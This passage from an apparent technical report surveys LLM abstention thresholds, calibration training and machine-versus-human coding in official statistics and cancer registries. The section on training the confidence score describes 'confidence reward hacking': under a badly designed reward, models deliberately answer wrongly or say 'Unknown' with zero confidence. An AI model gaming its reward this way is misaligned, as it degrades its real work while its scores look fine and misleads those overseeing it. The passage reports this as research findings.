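Moon tested whether the models could apply a threshold but lacked a good estimate of their chances of being correct. The test showed them their own answers with a stated probability of being correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. At stated probabilities from 60% to 85%, a model following the rule would answer when the threshold was 0.5 and abstain when it was 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, but the table shows that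 they hardly adjusted when they had to judge their own answers without a stated probability.

Moon then applied the threshold outside the model. The model always answered, and Moon used a second prompt to ask whether the answer was true. Moon took the probability of "true", corrected it with isotonic regression on labelled answers, and withheld the answer unless the result was above the threshold.

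| Threshold | Model decides (with extra line): answered / correct | Outside threshold: answered / correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 7% / 82% | 46% / 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% / 84% | 17% / 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% / 81% | 4% / 89% |

The outside threshold gave much better control of coverage, here the share of questions answered. Its score was clearly higher at 0.5, but the difference was uncertain at 0.75 and small at 0.9. The threshold also needed labels from similar questions. When Moon fitted the correction on TriviaQA questions and applied it to PopQA questions, the system scored worse at 0.75 than one that never answered.

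Moon concludes that a high abstention rate is not evidence that a model follows the stated threshold. An evaluation should also report whether decisions change with the threshold and which questions the model answers. Moon's result may not extend to the strongest models. Kalai and colleagues tested stated rules on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. Moon reports that all four abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, each scored below a model that always abstains.

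### Prompting with payoffs and principles

A more elaborate prompt can help. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked models to state their confidence, told them they would score +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining, and gave them five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." Whenever a model abstained, the study made it guess, to count how many of those questions it would have answered correctly.

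They compared this prompt with a plain question, a simple instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain, and an external threshold on verbalized confidence, set to give the same coverage. The results are for PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects.

| Model | Method | Answered | Wrong among answered | Correct answers withheld | ECE, all questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
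| GPT-5 mini | Plain question | 97% | 53.3% | 0.6% | – |
| GPT-5 mini | "I don't know" instruction | 29.0% | 22.0% | 53.2% | – |
| GPT-5 mini | Outside threshold | 56.4% | 32.3% | 17.8% | 0.172 |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 19.2% | 0.104 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Plain question | 99.9% | 44.4% | 0.1% | – |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | "I don't know" instruction | 70.4% | 32.5% | 16.4% | – |
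| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Outside threshold | 70.6% | 33.0% | 14.8% | 0.389 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% | 12.1% | 0.332 |
| Llama 3 8B | Plain question | 96.3% | 68.3% | 0.3% | – |
| Llama 3 8B | "I don't know" instruction | 0.2% | 12.1% | 99.4% | – |
| Llama 3 8B | Outside threshold | 44.7% | 57.1% | 36.1% | 0.533 |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% | 19.5% | 0.446 |

I-CALM improved calibration in all three models without any training, but its advantage in choosing which questions to answer was less consistent. Zong and colleagues report an average improvement of 28.7% over the outside threshold on their measure of abstention quality. Llama, the oldest and weakest of the three models, improved by 78% and Gemini by 16%, while GPT-5 mini got 8% worse.

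All the models answered questions on which the announced payoffs favored abstaining. Answering is worthwhile only if the probability $p$ of being correct satisfies $p - (1-p) > 0.4$, or $p > 0.7$, but just 64.5%, 67.8% and 48.5% of the models' answers were correct. GPT-5 mini averaged 0.29 per question it answered, when abstaining would have earned 0.4.

The same weakness appeared with extreme payoffs. In a version without the principles, raising the penalty for an error from 1 to 100 barely changed GPT-5 mini's error rate among answered questions, which went from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 lowered the error rate to 28.5%. But the model still answered about two thirds of the questions it would have got right, even though abstaining earned 40 times as much as a correct answer.

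### Training a model to follow the threshold

Moon also fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 2,300 questions. The training examples gave an answer if the estimated chance of being right exceeded the stated threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise. After training with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but 17% at 0.3, although a lower threshold should lead to more answers. After training with four thresholds, it answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64% answered at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75.

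Both versions were sensitive to prompt wording. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised the share of questions they answered at a threshold of 0.75 from 1% and 5% to about 93%. The same training with two thresholds worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored higher at 0.75, a threshold not used in training, than it would have by always abstaining. Moon ran that test only once.

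Reinforcement learning can use the scoring rule directly as the reward. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* describes 12 such runs on Qwen3-14B. None of the three variations on the training method gave a consistent improvement. Raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by only about two percentage points, whether or not the reward during training depended on the threshold.

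One possible reason is that training judges each reply's reward against the average for the model's other replies to the same question. In this version of the rule, a correct answer earns $1-t$, a wrong one earns $-t$ and abstaining earns 0. If all the replies are answers, $t$ lowers every reward by the same amount and cancels out. The threshold therefore affects training only when some replies abstain and others don't.

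Training a separate copy of the model to judge the original's answers worked better. On TriviaQA, the judge let through 30.9% of answers, of which 14.5% were wrong, while a calibrated outside threshold let through 20.2%, of which 23.0% were wrong. On NQ-Open, the judge let through 9.5% of answers, of which 43.0% were wrong, and the system again scored lower than it would have by always abstaining.

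### Training the confidence score

Instead of learning when to abstain, a model can learn to state an accurate confidence, which leaves the threshold for later. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, compared rewards for doing this. In one of them, based on the Brier score (the squared error of a probability), a model that states confidence $c$ earns

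$$1-(1-c)^2 \ \text{ if correct}, \qquad -c^2 \ \text{ if wrong}$$

This reward is closely related to the penalty rule. Imagine that the model faces every threshold from 0 to 1, answers at those below $c$ and abstains at the rest. Weighting each threshold by $2(1-t)$ and adding up the scores gives

$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2, \qquad -\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -c^2$$

If the true chance of being right is $p$, stating a confidence of $c = p$ maximizes the expected reward, which is then $p^2$. Because this rises with $p$, the model can't increase its expected reward by giving a wrong answer on purpose.

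Doubling the confidence terms, to $1-2(1-c)^2$ and $-2c^2$, removes that protection. The expected reward for honest confidence becomes $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 0.5. If the model has a 30% chance of answering correctly, an honest attempt earns −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking.

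The researchers observed this in one test using HotpotQA, where the model answers each question from ten supplied passages, only two of which are relevant. They removed two passages from each question, so some questions lost one or both relevant passages. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B after training.

| Reward | Both relevant passages present | One removed | Both removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
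| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier-based | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier-based, confidence terms doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

With the doubled terms, accuracy also fell to almost zero on DeepMath-103K, a set of hard mathematics problems, but hardly changed on an easier set. Some models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

On the easier mathematics set, the Brier-based reward produced well-calibrated confidence, while training for correctness alone left the model overconfident. The Brier-based reward lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points in the tests of Qwen2.5 3B. A reward that cannot be hacked in theory may still lower accuracy more in practice. One that penalises overconfidence more heavily lowered accuracy on the easiest DeepMath problems from 53.1% to 33.1%.

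The training takes a lot of computation. Each full run on this small model took 500 steps with 512 sampled answers per step, so 256,000 answers had to be generated and automatically marked.

### Training for accuracy and abstaining afterwards

A model trained to abstain may do well just because the training also improved its answers. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and withholding 30 answers removes 24 of the errors, leaving 16 errors in the other 70 answers. Training could reduce those 16 errors by getting the model to withhold more of its wrong answers or to answer more questions correctly.

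Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, separated the effect of better abstention from that of better answers in TruthRL, a training method that rewards correct answers with +1, abstentions with 0 and errors with −1. When TruthRL abstained, the original model would have been wrong 84.3% of the time. A threshold applied outside the model, which triggered abstention when repeated answers differed too much in meaning, did about as well, at 84.6%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

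They therefore trained models only to answer correctly, and used a threshold on a confidence score, applied outside the model, to decide when to abstain. The score came from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. The table gives the average error rate among answered questions, with coverage matched within each row.

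| Compared with | Trained to abstain | Original model, outside threshold | Trained for accuracy, outside threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R-Tuning (fine-tuning on "I don't know" examples) | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO (reinforcement learning with changing rewards) | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The outside threshold has a small advantage over TruthRL. It won 17 of 27 comparisons against three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, and most of its average advantage came from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model. Its larger benefit is control over coverage, because changing the threshold changes coverage immediately, while retraining TruthRL with different rewards moved it by less than five percentage points in eight of nine cases.

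The probe adds little computation, but it needs labelled answers and access to the model's activations, which users of commercial models generally don't have. It also has to be refitted after training, because training for accuracy often weakened the model's own confidence signals.

### From factual questions to documents

These results apply only partly to documents. A model answering from memory often fails because it never learned the fact, and Kalai and colleagues trace many such errors to facts that appear only once in the training data. An invoice's total is on the page, so errors are more likely to come from a smudged digit or from choosing the net amount instead of the gross. A model that abstains on obscure facts may not detect either problem, and the unreliability of verbalized confidence on invoices suggests that models often don't. But documents allow outside checks, such as searching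 the page for the extracted value.

Tan and colleagues' altered HotpotQA is closer to document work because the evidence is sometimes missing. With both relevant passages removed, the model trained for correctness still got 21.0% of answers right, from memory or by guessing. These counted as successes in the test, but an extraction system should not return a value that the document does not contain, even if it is true. The doubled reward also lowered accuracy when both relevant passages were present, from 62.7% to 53.0%. On the original HotpotQA, where no passages were missing in training or testing, it lowered accuracy only from 65.7% to 65.1%. A badly designed reward, combined with training documents that lack the answer, may therefore make a model abstain on documents that contain it.

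The penalty rule also needs to change for extraction, because "this invoice has no purchase order number" can be a correct answer, while "I don't know" is never correct for the factual questions in these tests. The rule should score "absent" like any other answer, giving 1 if it is right and a penalty if it is wrong, and give 0 only when the model passes the field to a person. The schema therefore needs separate values for "absent" and "unclear". Suppose 700 of 1,000 invoices have a purchase order number, and 20 of those numbers are illegible. If the model can only give a number or leave the field blank, abstaining on those 20 invoices records them as having no number. If the system accepts blanks, these errors will go unnoticed.

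Tan and colleagues do not settle how a model should express missing information. The model could reply "not enough information" with full confidence, or guess with a confidence near zero. For the 300 invoices that really have no number, a confidence threshold outside the model would accept the "not enough information" replies and send every guess to a reviewer.

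## Work injury records: a threshold tested against expert codes

To set a threshold well, an organisation needs to know how often its reviewers are wrong. Few organisations have measured this, but the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has. Its annual Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses (SOII) collects about 300,000 short descriptions of injuries and illnesses at work. Since 2014, a computer has assigned some of the codes used to turn these descriptions into statistics.

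The system is a trained classifier, not a generative model. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, it used logistic regression for survey years 2014 to 2017 and has used neural networks since. The version introduced for 2021 started as an open-source language model (Oh 2024, *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*), but the Bureau trained it further on its own coded cases to choose among the official codes. The system is relevant here because the Bureau has published both its escalation rule and the error rates of its human coders.

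In a typical case, a sanitation worker mopping a gym slips on the wet floor and breaks an arm. The record needs codes for the occupation (janitor), the nature of the injury (fracture), the body part (arm), the event (a fall from slipping), the source (the floor) and sometimes a secondary source. There are about 800 codes for occupation and 1,400 for source. *Automated Coding of Worker Injury Narratives* (Measure, 2014) estimates that the initial coding took 25,000 hours of work a year. Simple keyword rules would not have saved much of that time, because more than 80% of the 10,325 janitors and cleaners in the 2011 survey had job titles that included neither "janitor" nor "cleaner".

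### Scoring people and the machine against experts

The 2014 paper scored the machine by how often it matched the code already on file. Three trained coders who recoded the same cases matched that code for only 47.6% of events and 80.0% of body parts. These figures measure agreement, so they cannot show which code was wrong when two differed.

Measure (2017), in *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding*, used a better standard. The Bureau took 1,000 random cases from 2011, hid their codes and sent each case to three experts in different regions. The experts coded the cases without discussing them, and national office experts settled their disagreements. Measure then scored both the machine's codes and the codes originally on file against the experts' final codes. The codes on file came from the ordinary human process, which included automatic consistency checks and reviews at state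 and national level.

| Field | Human process | Logistic regression | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occupation | 68.3% | 75.0% | 78.6% |
| Nature | 80.4% | 88.3% | 91.1% |
| Body part | 84.4% | 88.4% | 91.9% |
| Event | 52.4% | 61.3% | 69.8% |
| Source | 62.8% | 66.7% | 75.8% |

A later presentation, Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, gives slightly different figures, such as 74.3% for the computer and 68.3% for the human process on occupation, and 61.7% and 52.2% respectively on event.

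The poor human results are partly due to the task itself. The experts agreed with each other only 70.4% of the time on average. A job title such as "firefighter/paramedic" fits two codes, and even a careful coder can't tell which one is right.

Many of the wrong codes were also close to the right ones. When Measure compared only the first two digits of each code, the human process's score on event rose from 52.4% to 82.1%. The older model, logistic regression, then fell slightly behind people on event (81.4%) and source (77.1% against 78.7%), though the neural network stayed ahead on every field. So whether logistic regression was better than people depended on how much detail the user of the statistics needed.

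### Choosing the threshold by the quality of the mixture

Measure reports that the classifier's probabilities were well calibrated. The expert codes make it possible to choose a threshold directly:

1. Take a candidate threshold between 0 and 100%.
2. For each test case, use the machine's code if its probability is above the threshold, and the human code otherwise.
3. Score this mixture against the expert codes.
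4. Repeat with other thresholds, and keep the one that gives the best overall quality.

If $s_i$ is the machine's confidence on case $i$, and $m_i$ and $h_i$ are 1 when the machine's code and the human code are correct and 0 otherwise, the accuracy of the mixture at threshold $t$ is

$$A(t) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i:\, s_i > t} m_i \;+\; \sum_{i:\, s_i \le t} h_i\right)$$

Here is a made-up example with 1,000 cases:

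| Machine's confidence | Cases | Machine correct | Human correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 0.9 | 500 | 480 | 420 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 160 | 140 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 150 | 90 | 93 |
| 0.5 or below | 150 | 45 | 75 |

People alone get 728 cases right, and the machine alone gets 775. Combining them gets 788 right with a threshold of 0.9, 808 with 0.7 and 805 with 0.5. The best combination is more accurate than the machine alone, even though people are less accurate overall, because people do better than the machine on the cases where it is unsure.

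The method finds the point where the machine stops being more accurate than people on the same cases. It matches the earlier cost formula for fallible reviewers when a review costs nothing, but doesn't require a separate estimate of the reviewers' error rate. When people are often wrong, the threshold can be low. A 65% chance of being right would be unacceptable for an invoice total, but an injury event code with that chance may well be better than a human coder's choice.

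Leaving out the work of review is a weakness. In the example, lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 loses three correct codes but halves the number of cases people must review, from 300 to 150. A difference of three cases in 1,000 could easily be chance, so most offices would be right to choose 0.5. The chosen threshold also needs testing on a second sample. Measure's presentation gives neither the thresholds the Bureau settled on nor the accuracy of the final mixture.

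The human codes in the test also date from 2011, before the Bureau used automatic coding. They show how well people did on the cases that are hard for the machine, but those people were coding every case and did not know which ones the machine would defer. The experiment with clinicians suggested that knowing a machine has deferred may change what people decide.

### From a quarter of occupation codes to most codes

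The Bureau of Labor Statistics expanded the system slowly. Oh notes that the Bureau first used it only for review. The table gives the percentage of codes assigned automatically, from the Bureau's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*.

| Survey year | Occupation | Nature | Body part | Source | Secondary source | Event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
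| 2015 | 60 | 42 | 57 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2016 | 75 | 70 | 68 | 25 | 0 | 14 |
| 2017 | 77 | 70 | 68 | 46 | 0 | 46 |
| 2018 | 86 | 94 | 93 | 74 | 0 | 59 |
| 2019 | 90 | 94 | 91 | 71 | 91 | 73 |
| 2020 | 65 | 73 | 70 | 50 | 73 | 66 |
| 2021 | 81 | 95 | 91 | 94 | 93 | 95 |
| 2022 | 83 | 95 | 95 | 92 | 94 | 93 |
| 2023 | 89 | 72 | 82 | 84 | 79 | 81 |

The machine began coding event and source, the fields where it was least accurate, later than the other main fields. In the latest year of the table, it assigned between 72% and 89% of the codes in each field.

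The two falls have different causes. In 2020 the Bureau of Labor Statistics sent every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona" to human coders, regardless of the classifier's confidence score. That was sensible, because a classifier can give a high score to a kind of case that was not in its training data. The Bureau later added these cases to the training data and began coding such cases automatically.

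For 2023 the Bureau adopted a new edition of its injury classification and had to convert its old training data. The revision was large enough to cause a break in the published statistics, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). Automatic coding fell in all five injury fields. The new codes are the likely reason, because automatic coding rose for occupation, which uses a separate classification.

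### Holding back a sample

To handle unexpected changes, Measure advises moving slowly, keeping people involved, and holding back a sample of cases for continual reassessment. In practice, people code some cases that would otherwise have been coded automatically, and the office compares their codes with the machine's. The sample reveals errors that would otherwise go unnoticed and provides new human codes for training, not only from cases that were hard for the machine.

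The comparison can mislead when people make more mistakes than the machine. Suppose that on accepted cases the machine is right 95% of the time and people 85%, with independent errors. Out of 1,000 held-back codes, the machine and people would disagree on at least 185, and the machine would be right on about 142 of those. An office that counted every disagreement as a machine error would wrongly conclude that its system was failing. An expert has to settle the disagreements, and should also check some cases where the two agree, since both can make the same mistake.

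A change in the input can also overwhelm the reviewers. Insee, the French statistics institute, assigns an activity code to every newly registered business. Insee's *Classification of business activities by machine learning* (2026) reports that when registration moved to a single online portal, whole sentences with spelling mistakes replaced short entries such as "BAKERY", automatic coding dropped to 30%, and staff could not keep up. A threshold can keep doubtful codes out of the register, but the institute still needs enough staff to deal with them.

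### The planned test of suggested codes

The Bureau also considered showing the machine's suggestions to its coders. *Note to Reviewer* (Kaplan, 2015) describes a planned study in which 1,260 online workers would each assign job titles to 24 invented injury cases. Most would see three suggestions, and a control group would see none. Some would read that the program was highly accurate, others that it might make mistakes. The study would also vary whether people saw probabilities, ranks or neither, and whether the suggestions appeared before or after their own first choice.

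The Bureau does not appear to have published any results. The three suggestions always included the correct title, so the design could not have measured what people do when the correct title is missing, which is when bias from the suggestions would do the most harm.

Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, cite their earlier finding that suggestions reduced expert coders' workload by 37.5% while the results remained valid.

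### Language models in official coding

Statistical agencies have begun to use language models for similar work, mainly to code occupations and industries. The US Census Bureau introduced one in late 2025 for the American Community Survey, which produces over 2 million descriptions of jobs and industries a year. *From Legacy Autocoders to Large Language Models* (Beckhusen, Laughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, a version of Meta's Llama that the agency fine-tuned on codes assigned by its clerks. It outputs probabilities for the official codes rather than text, so it cannot invent a code.

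The Census Bureau chose its threshold differently from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. At its threshold of 0.82, the error rate is about 6%, the most it allows its clerks. The two agencies probably measure error differently, so this limit may be less strict than it appears beside the 32% of occupation codes that the injury survey's human process got wrong. It is unclear from the presentation what the Census Bureau compared the codes with.

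The new system codes 70% of industries and 68% of occupations automatically, up from 54% and 43% with the older software. It codes both for only 52% of cases, up from 28%. Even so, clerks receive about 500,000 fewer cases a year. However, a run now takes about six hours, up from 20 minutes.

Insee has used generative models to prepare training data, which might help with the kind of disruption the injury survey had in 2023. When the European classification of business activities changed, 52% of the 2.7 million records used to train Insee's classifier had an old code that could correspond to several new ones. Insee's *Recoding NACE 2.0 to NACE 2.1 with LLMs* (2026) describes how three model setups each chose one of the possible new codes based on the record's description, and a majority vote decided the final code. This method was 78% accurate on about 30,000 records that experts had coded.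 A conventional classifier trained on the new labels reached about 80%, matching its predecessor's accuracy with the old codes. Two of the three setups used the same model, Qwen3-235B, with and without extra reasoning, so they may make the same mistakes.

Langezaal and colleagues tested a generative model without labelled training cases. For each of 36,062 jobs in a cancer study, a search program found the 30 closest entries in the official index of occupations. Qwen3-14B, a small model that can run on an ordinary computer, narrowed these to five and then chose one. Its choice matched the final human code 42.6% of the time at the most detailed level, compared with 17.7% to 26.0% for three older tools. Human coding centres had agreed with each other on 51% to 56% of the jobs.

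The search and shortlist explain many of the failures. The right code was among the first 30 entries for 87.8% of jobs but among the final five for only 69.4%, so it was already missing before the last step for nearly a third of jobs. Some errors were also systematic. The model coded only 2.3% of bookkeepers correctly and put 55.5% in a neighbouring category of accounting clerks.

Langezaal and colleagues ran the process five times per job and took the majority answer, rerunning it to break any ties. This always produces a code, but it discards a self-consistency score that they could have used to send doubtful jobs to a human coder.

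Sometimes a human coder cannot help either, because the description lacks the necessary detail. Kaplan notes that the injury survey's coders often have to call employers back for more information. Two survey tools put doubtful cases first to the respondent, who knows the answer. In *SOCbot* (2026), a language model codes a person's job during the interview and asks about tasks, industry or qualifications when the job title is not enough. Its reliability was comparable to that of trained coders. The Office for National Statistics' *Survey Assist* describes a similar tool that asks extra questions in the UK's labour force survey.

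## Cancer pathology reports: accuracy targets and transfer between registries

Pathologists write reports on the tumours they examine, and cancer registries turn the text into codes. The Surveillance, Epidemiology, and End Results (SEER) programme brings together registries that cover about 48% of the US population. They record more than 850,000 new cases a year, according to the National Cancer Institute (NCI), which runs the programme. SEER sets an accuracy target, and staff code whatever its software can't code to that standard. The Bureau of Labor Statistics instead chose its thresholds to get the best mixture of machine and human codes.

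### How a report gets its codes

Two programs process each electronic report. Both are classifiers trained on millions of registry reports, not generative models. OncoID determines whether the report concerns a cancer that the registry must record (a "reportable" one). OncoIE assigns codes for the cancer's site, subsite, histology (tumour type), laterality (side of the body) and behaviour (such as whether it is invasive). There are 70 possible sites, 324 subsites and 626 histologies.

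The staff manual, SEER's *Screening for Reportability* (2025), sets out the escalation rule. OncoIE returns one yes/no flag for the whole report and one for each field:

1. If the whole-report flag is on, the system codes the report automatically. At this level, accuracy is above 97% for each field and for all fields together.
2. If that flag is off but those for site, histology, behaviour and laterality are all on, the system codes some reports automatically and sends a random sample to staff as a check.
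3. Otherwise, a member of staff codes the report.

The system can use a broader code when its confidence is high enough for the site but not for the subsite. For most sites, it does this by adding a 9 to the site code, so lung (C34) becomes lung with no part specified (C349).

Staff see up to three suggestions for each field, ranked by score. The manual warns that the scores are not probabilities and that all three suggestions may be wrong. Showing the suggestions risks automation bias on the reports that were hardest for the model.

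OncoID, by contrast, does not send the reports it rejects to staff for coding. It uses them to update its information about the patient, and some registries then delete them. A cancer that OncoID misses therefore goes unnoticed unless an optional random check finds it or another record reveals the case.

In March 2024, NCI said that 23–27% of pathology reports were coded automatically, with over 98% accuracy across all fields, saving about 14,000 staff hours a year. By September, the share was about 32%, or about 270,000 reports, at the same accuracy, according to Hanson (2024) in *AI in Medicine*. NCI aimed to reach 50% by the end of the year.

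### Training a classifier to abstain

Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2020), in *Why I'm not Answering*, tested the method behind this system on about 320,000 reports from Louisiana and Kentucky. They gave the classifier an extra "abstain" output for each field. If $a$ is the probability of abstaining and $\ell$ is the usual cross-entropy penalty on the remaining categories, training minimises

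$$(1-a)\,\ell + \alpha \log\frac{1}{1-a}$$

Abstaining reduces the first term but increases the second, which $\alpha$ controls. For a group of reports that the model can't distinguish, the best $a$ is 0 if their average penalty $\ell$ is below $\alpha$, and $1 - \alpha/\ell$ if it is above.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5. On a clear report, where the correct code gets a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 0.11 and the model should always answer. On a confusing report, where the correct code gets 0.2, the penalty is 1.61 and the best probability of abstaining is 0.69. Training adjusts $\alpha$ to trade accuracy against abstention. Reaching a target this way does not give the statistical guarantee of Learn-Then-Test.

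The researchers wanted the classifier to abstain on at most 50% of reports and to be at least 95% accurate on those it accepted. When they couldn't meet both goals, they prioritized the abstention limit. They also tested the classifier on reports from Utah and New Jersey, which it had not seen in training.

| Field | Abstained | Errors, all reports | Errors, accepted reports | Utah and New Jersey: abstained | Utah and New Jersey: errors, accepted reports |
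| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour | 0.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 3.4 |
| Site | 24.5 | 8.0 | 1.2 | 28.9 | 2.0 |
| Laterality | 43.9 | 8.7 | 1.6 | 48.2 | 2.6 |
| Histology | 38.8 | 22.4 | 9.7 | 47.4 | 12.1 |
| Grade | 24.1 | 23.3 | 16.7 | 29.7 | 21.8 |
| Subsite | 20.4 | 34.9 | 26.3 | 21.7 | 28.6 |

Errors on site fell almost sevenfold, but errors on grade and subsite fell by less than a third, and three of the six fields missed the 95% target. These results are more uneven than the abstract's summary, which is that errors fell by factors of two to five, with abstention on 25–45% of reports.

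The classifier abstained more often in the new states, so it withheld some reports it would have misclassified. This only partly offset the change in documents, because errors among the accepted reports also rose, by more than half for site and laterality.

An ordinary classifier without the extra output was about equally accurate on the reports the abstaining classifier accepted. The new training method had therefore identified the difficult reports without improving the answers on the rest, and a threshold on an ordinary confidence score might do the same. *Deep learning uncertainty quantification for clinical text classification* (2024) supports this. It tested several methods that need no retraining, and on reports like those in training, they all reached the accuracy target with fewer rejections than the abstaining classifier.

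Many of the difficult reports concerned cancer that had spread. The registry codes the place where a cancer began, but a report may describe a sample from a lymph node or another organ. In the training data, all reports on the same tumour also share one label, regardless of what each report contains. Of 320 breast cancer reports on which the classifier abstained, 64% contained the word "breast", so a missing keyword was often not the problem.

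### Requiring every field to be reliable

A later version had a stricter accuracy target of 97% for each field and no limit on how often it could abstain. Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025), in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, trained and tested it on 1.04 million reports.

| | Site | Histology | Subsite | Laterality | Behaviour | All five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
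| Accuracy without abstaining | 91.8% | 78.6% | 68.7% | 91.7% | 98.0% | 52.2% |
| Abstention at the 97% target | 17.5% | 78.5% | 72.0% | 21.5% | 0.3% | 87.3% |

The classifier accepted all five fields on 12.7% of reports. This share could not exceed 21.5%, the share of reports on which it accepted histology. If the classifier had abstained on each field independently, the share would have been about 4%. The actual figure is between the two because a report that is hard to classify in one field is often, but not always, hard to classify in others.

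SEER's live system does better, partly because it uses a newer model that also reads the other reports on the same case. The broader site codes also help, because an uncertain subsite no longer blocks an otherwise reliable report.

A classifier can also meet an average accuracy target while abstaining on almost every report in a rare category. In the 2025 study, the classifier correctly coded 39.8% of reports on ductal carcinoma, the most common breast cancer, and abstained on nearly all the others. For mixed ductal and lobular carcinoma, which had 9,258 reports in the data, it abstained on 94.1% and miscoded the other 5.9%. These were all silent errors, even though overall accuracy on histology was above 97%.

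Some of those errors may be in the labels. One report was labeled "mixed", but its text described only ductal carcinoma. Even so, statistics based only on automatically coded reports would overstate the share of common cancers until staff coded the rest.

### Moving a filter from Seattle to Kentucky

OncoID was first trained on reports from the Seattle registry, where it was 98.6% accurate, but in Kentucky it sent staff too many irrelevant reports. In *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* (2026), Hands, Huang and colleagues trained a new version from scratch using a collection of 1.38 million Kentucky reports and compared it with the Seattle model on 418,166 others.

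They trained three versions, which differed in how strongly the training favoured catching reportable reports over avoiding false alarms.

| Model | Reportable reports missed | False alarms among non-reportable reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seattle | 1.0% | 18.3% |
| Kentucky, no extra weight | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Kentucky, 15 to 1 | 0.3% | 9.7% |
| Kentucky, 30 to 1 | 0.2% | 12.8% |

The researchers chose the 15 to 1 version because it missed the fewest reports of the versions with a false alarm rate below 10%. They made this choice using the test set, but with only three candidates and so many reports, that probably inflated its measured performance very little.

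In the table, the 15-to-1 version catches about 3,200 more reportable reports than the version with no extra weight and raises about 20,000 more false alarms, or about six for each extra report caught. The 30-to-1 version catches only about 150 more than the 15-to-1 version and raises about 8,000 more false alarms, or roughly 50 for each extra report. The 15-to-1 version is therefore the best of the three if missing a reportable report is worse than about six unnecessary reviews but not as bad as about 50.

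The missed reports were concentrated in rare cancers. Among reports linked to a known case, the model missed 0.01% for breast cancer and 0.05% for lung cancer, the two most common sites. The highest miss rates were for sites such as the tongue, mouth and gum, which had few training examples. The overall miss rate of 0.3% mostly reflects common cancers, so it is a poor measure of how well the filter finds rare ones.

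Within Kentucky, false alarm rates also differed widely between the facilities that sent reports, with no clear relation to how many they sent. Software updates could also change the results. When the researchers reran the Seattle model on reports it had previously rejected, it flagged 1.8% of them because the program that extracts the text had changed.

### What the test could not count

The researchers filled about half of the test set with reports that the Seattle model had rejected, so that it would resemble the incoming stream of reports. Nobody had checked these reports, and the researchers treated them all as non-reportable. If the Seattle model had missed a cancer in one of them, its rejection still counted as correct, and the Kentucky model was marked as raising a false alarm if it caught the cancer. The missed-report rates therefore cover only reports that had already passed either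 the Seattle model or an older filter.

The unchecked half also affects the false alarm rates. On the reports that staff had labelled, the rates were 81.9% for the Seattle model and 29.0% for the Kentucky model. This comparison is biased against the Seattle model, since staff had received many of the irrelevant reports only because that model had flagged them.

Hands and colleagues also ran a blinded audit of 600 reports from the test set, 300 labelled reportable and 300 non-reportable. Two members of staff read each report independently, and a third settled disagreements. The reviewers reclassified 62 of the reportable reports as non-reportable, and only one of the non-reportable reports as reportable. The original labels came from one person sorting reports quickly, with instructions to keep anything that might matter, so they were biased towards "reportable".

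The Kentucky model had learned the same bias toward flagging reports, and it flagged 61 of those 62. If the audit's results hold for the whole test set, about 32,000 reports that counted as correct detections were false alarms. Correcting for them would raise the false alarm rate from 9.7% to about 19%.

Label errors, by contrast, inflated the missed-report rate. The researchers read 30 of the 478 reports counted as missed and found nothing reportable in 26. The other four all described rare conditions. Compared with its measured results, the model probably missed fewer cancers but spared staff less unnecessary work.

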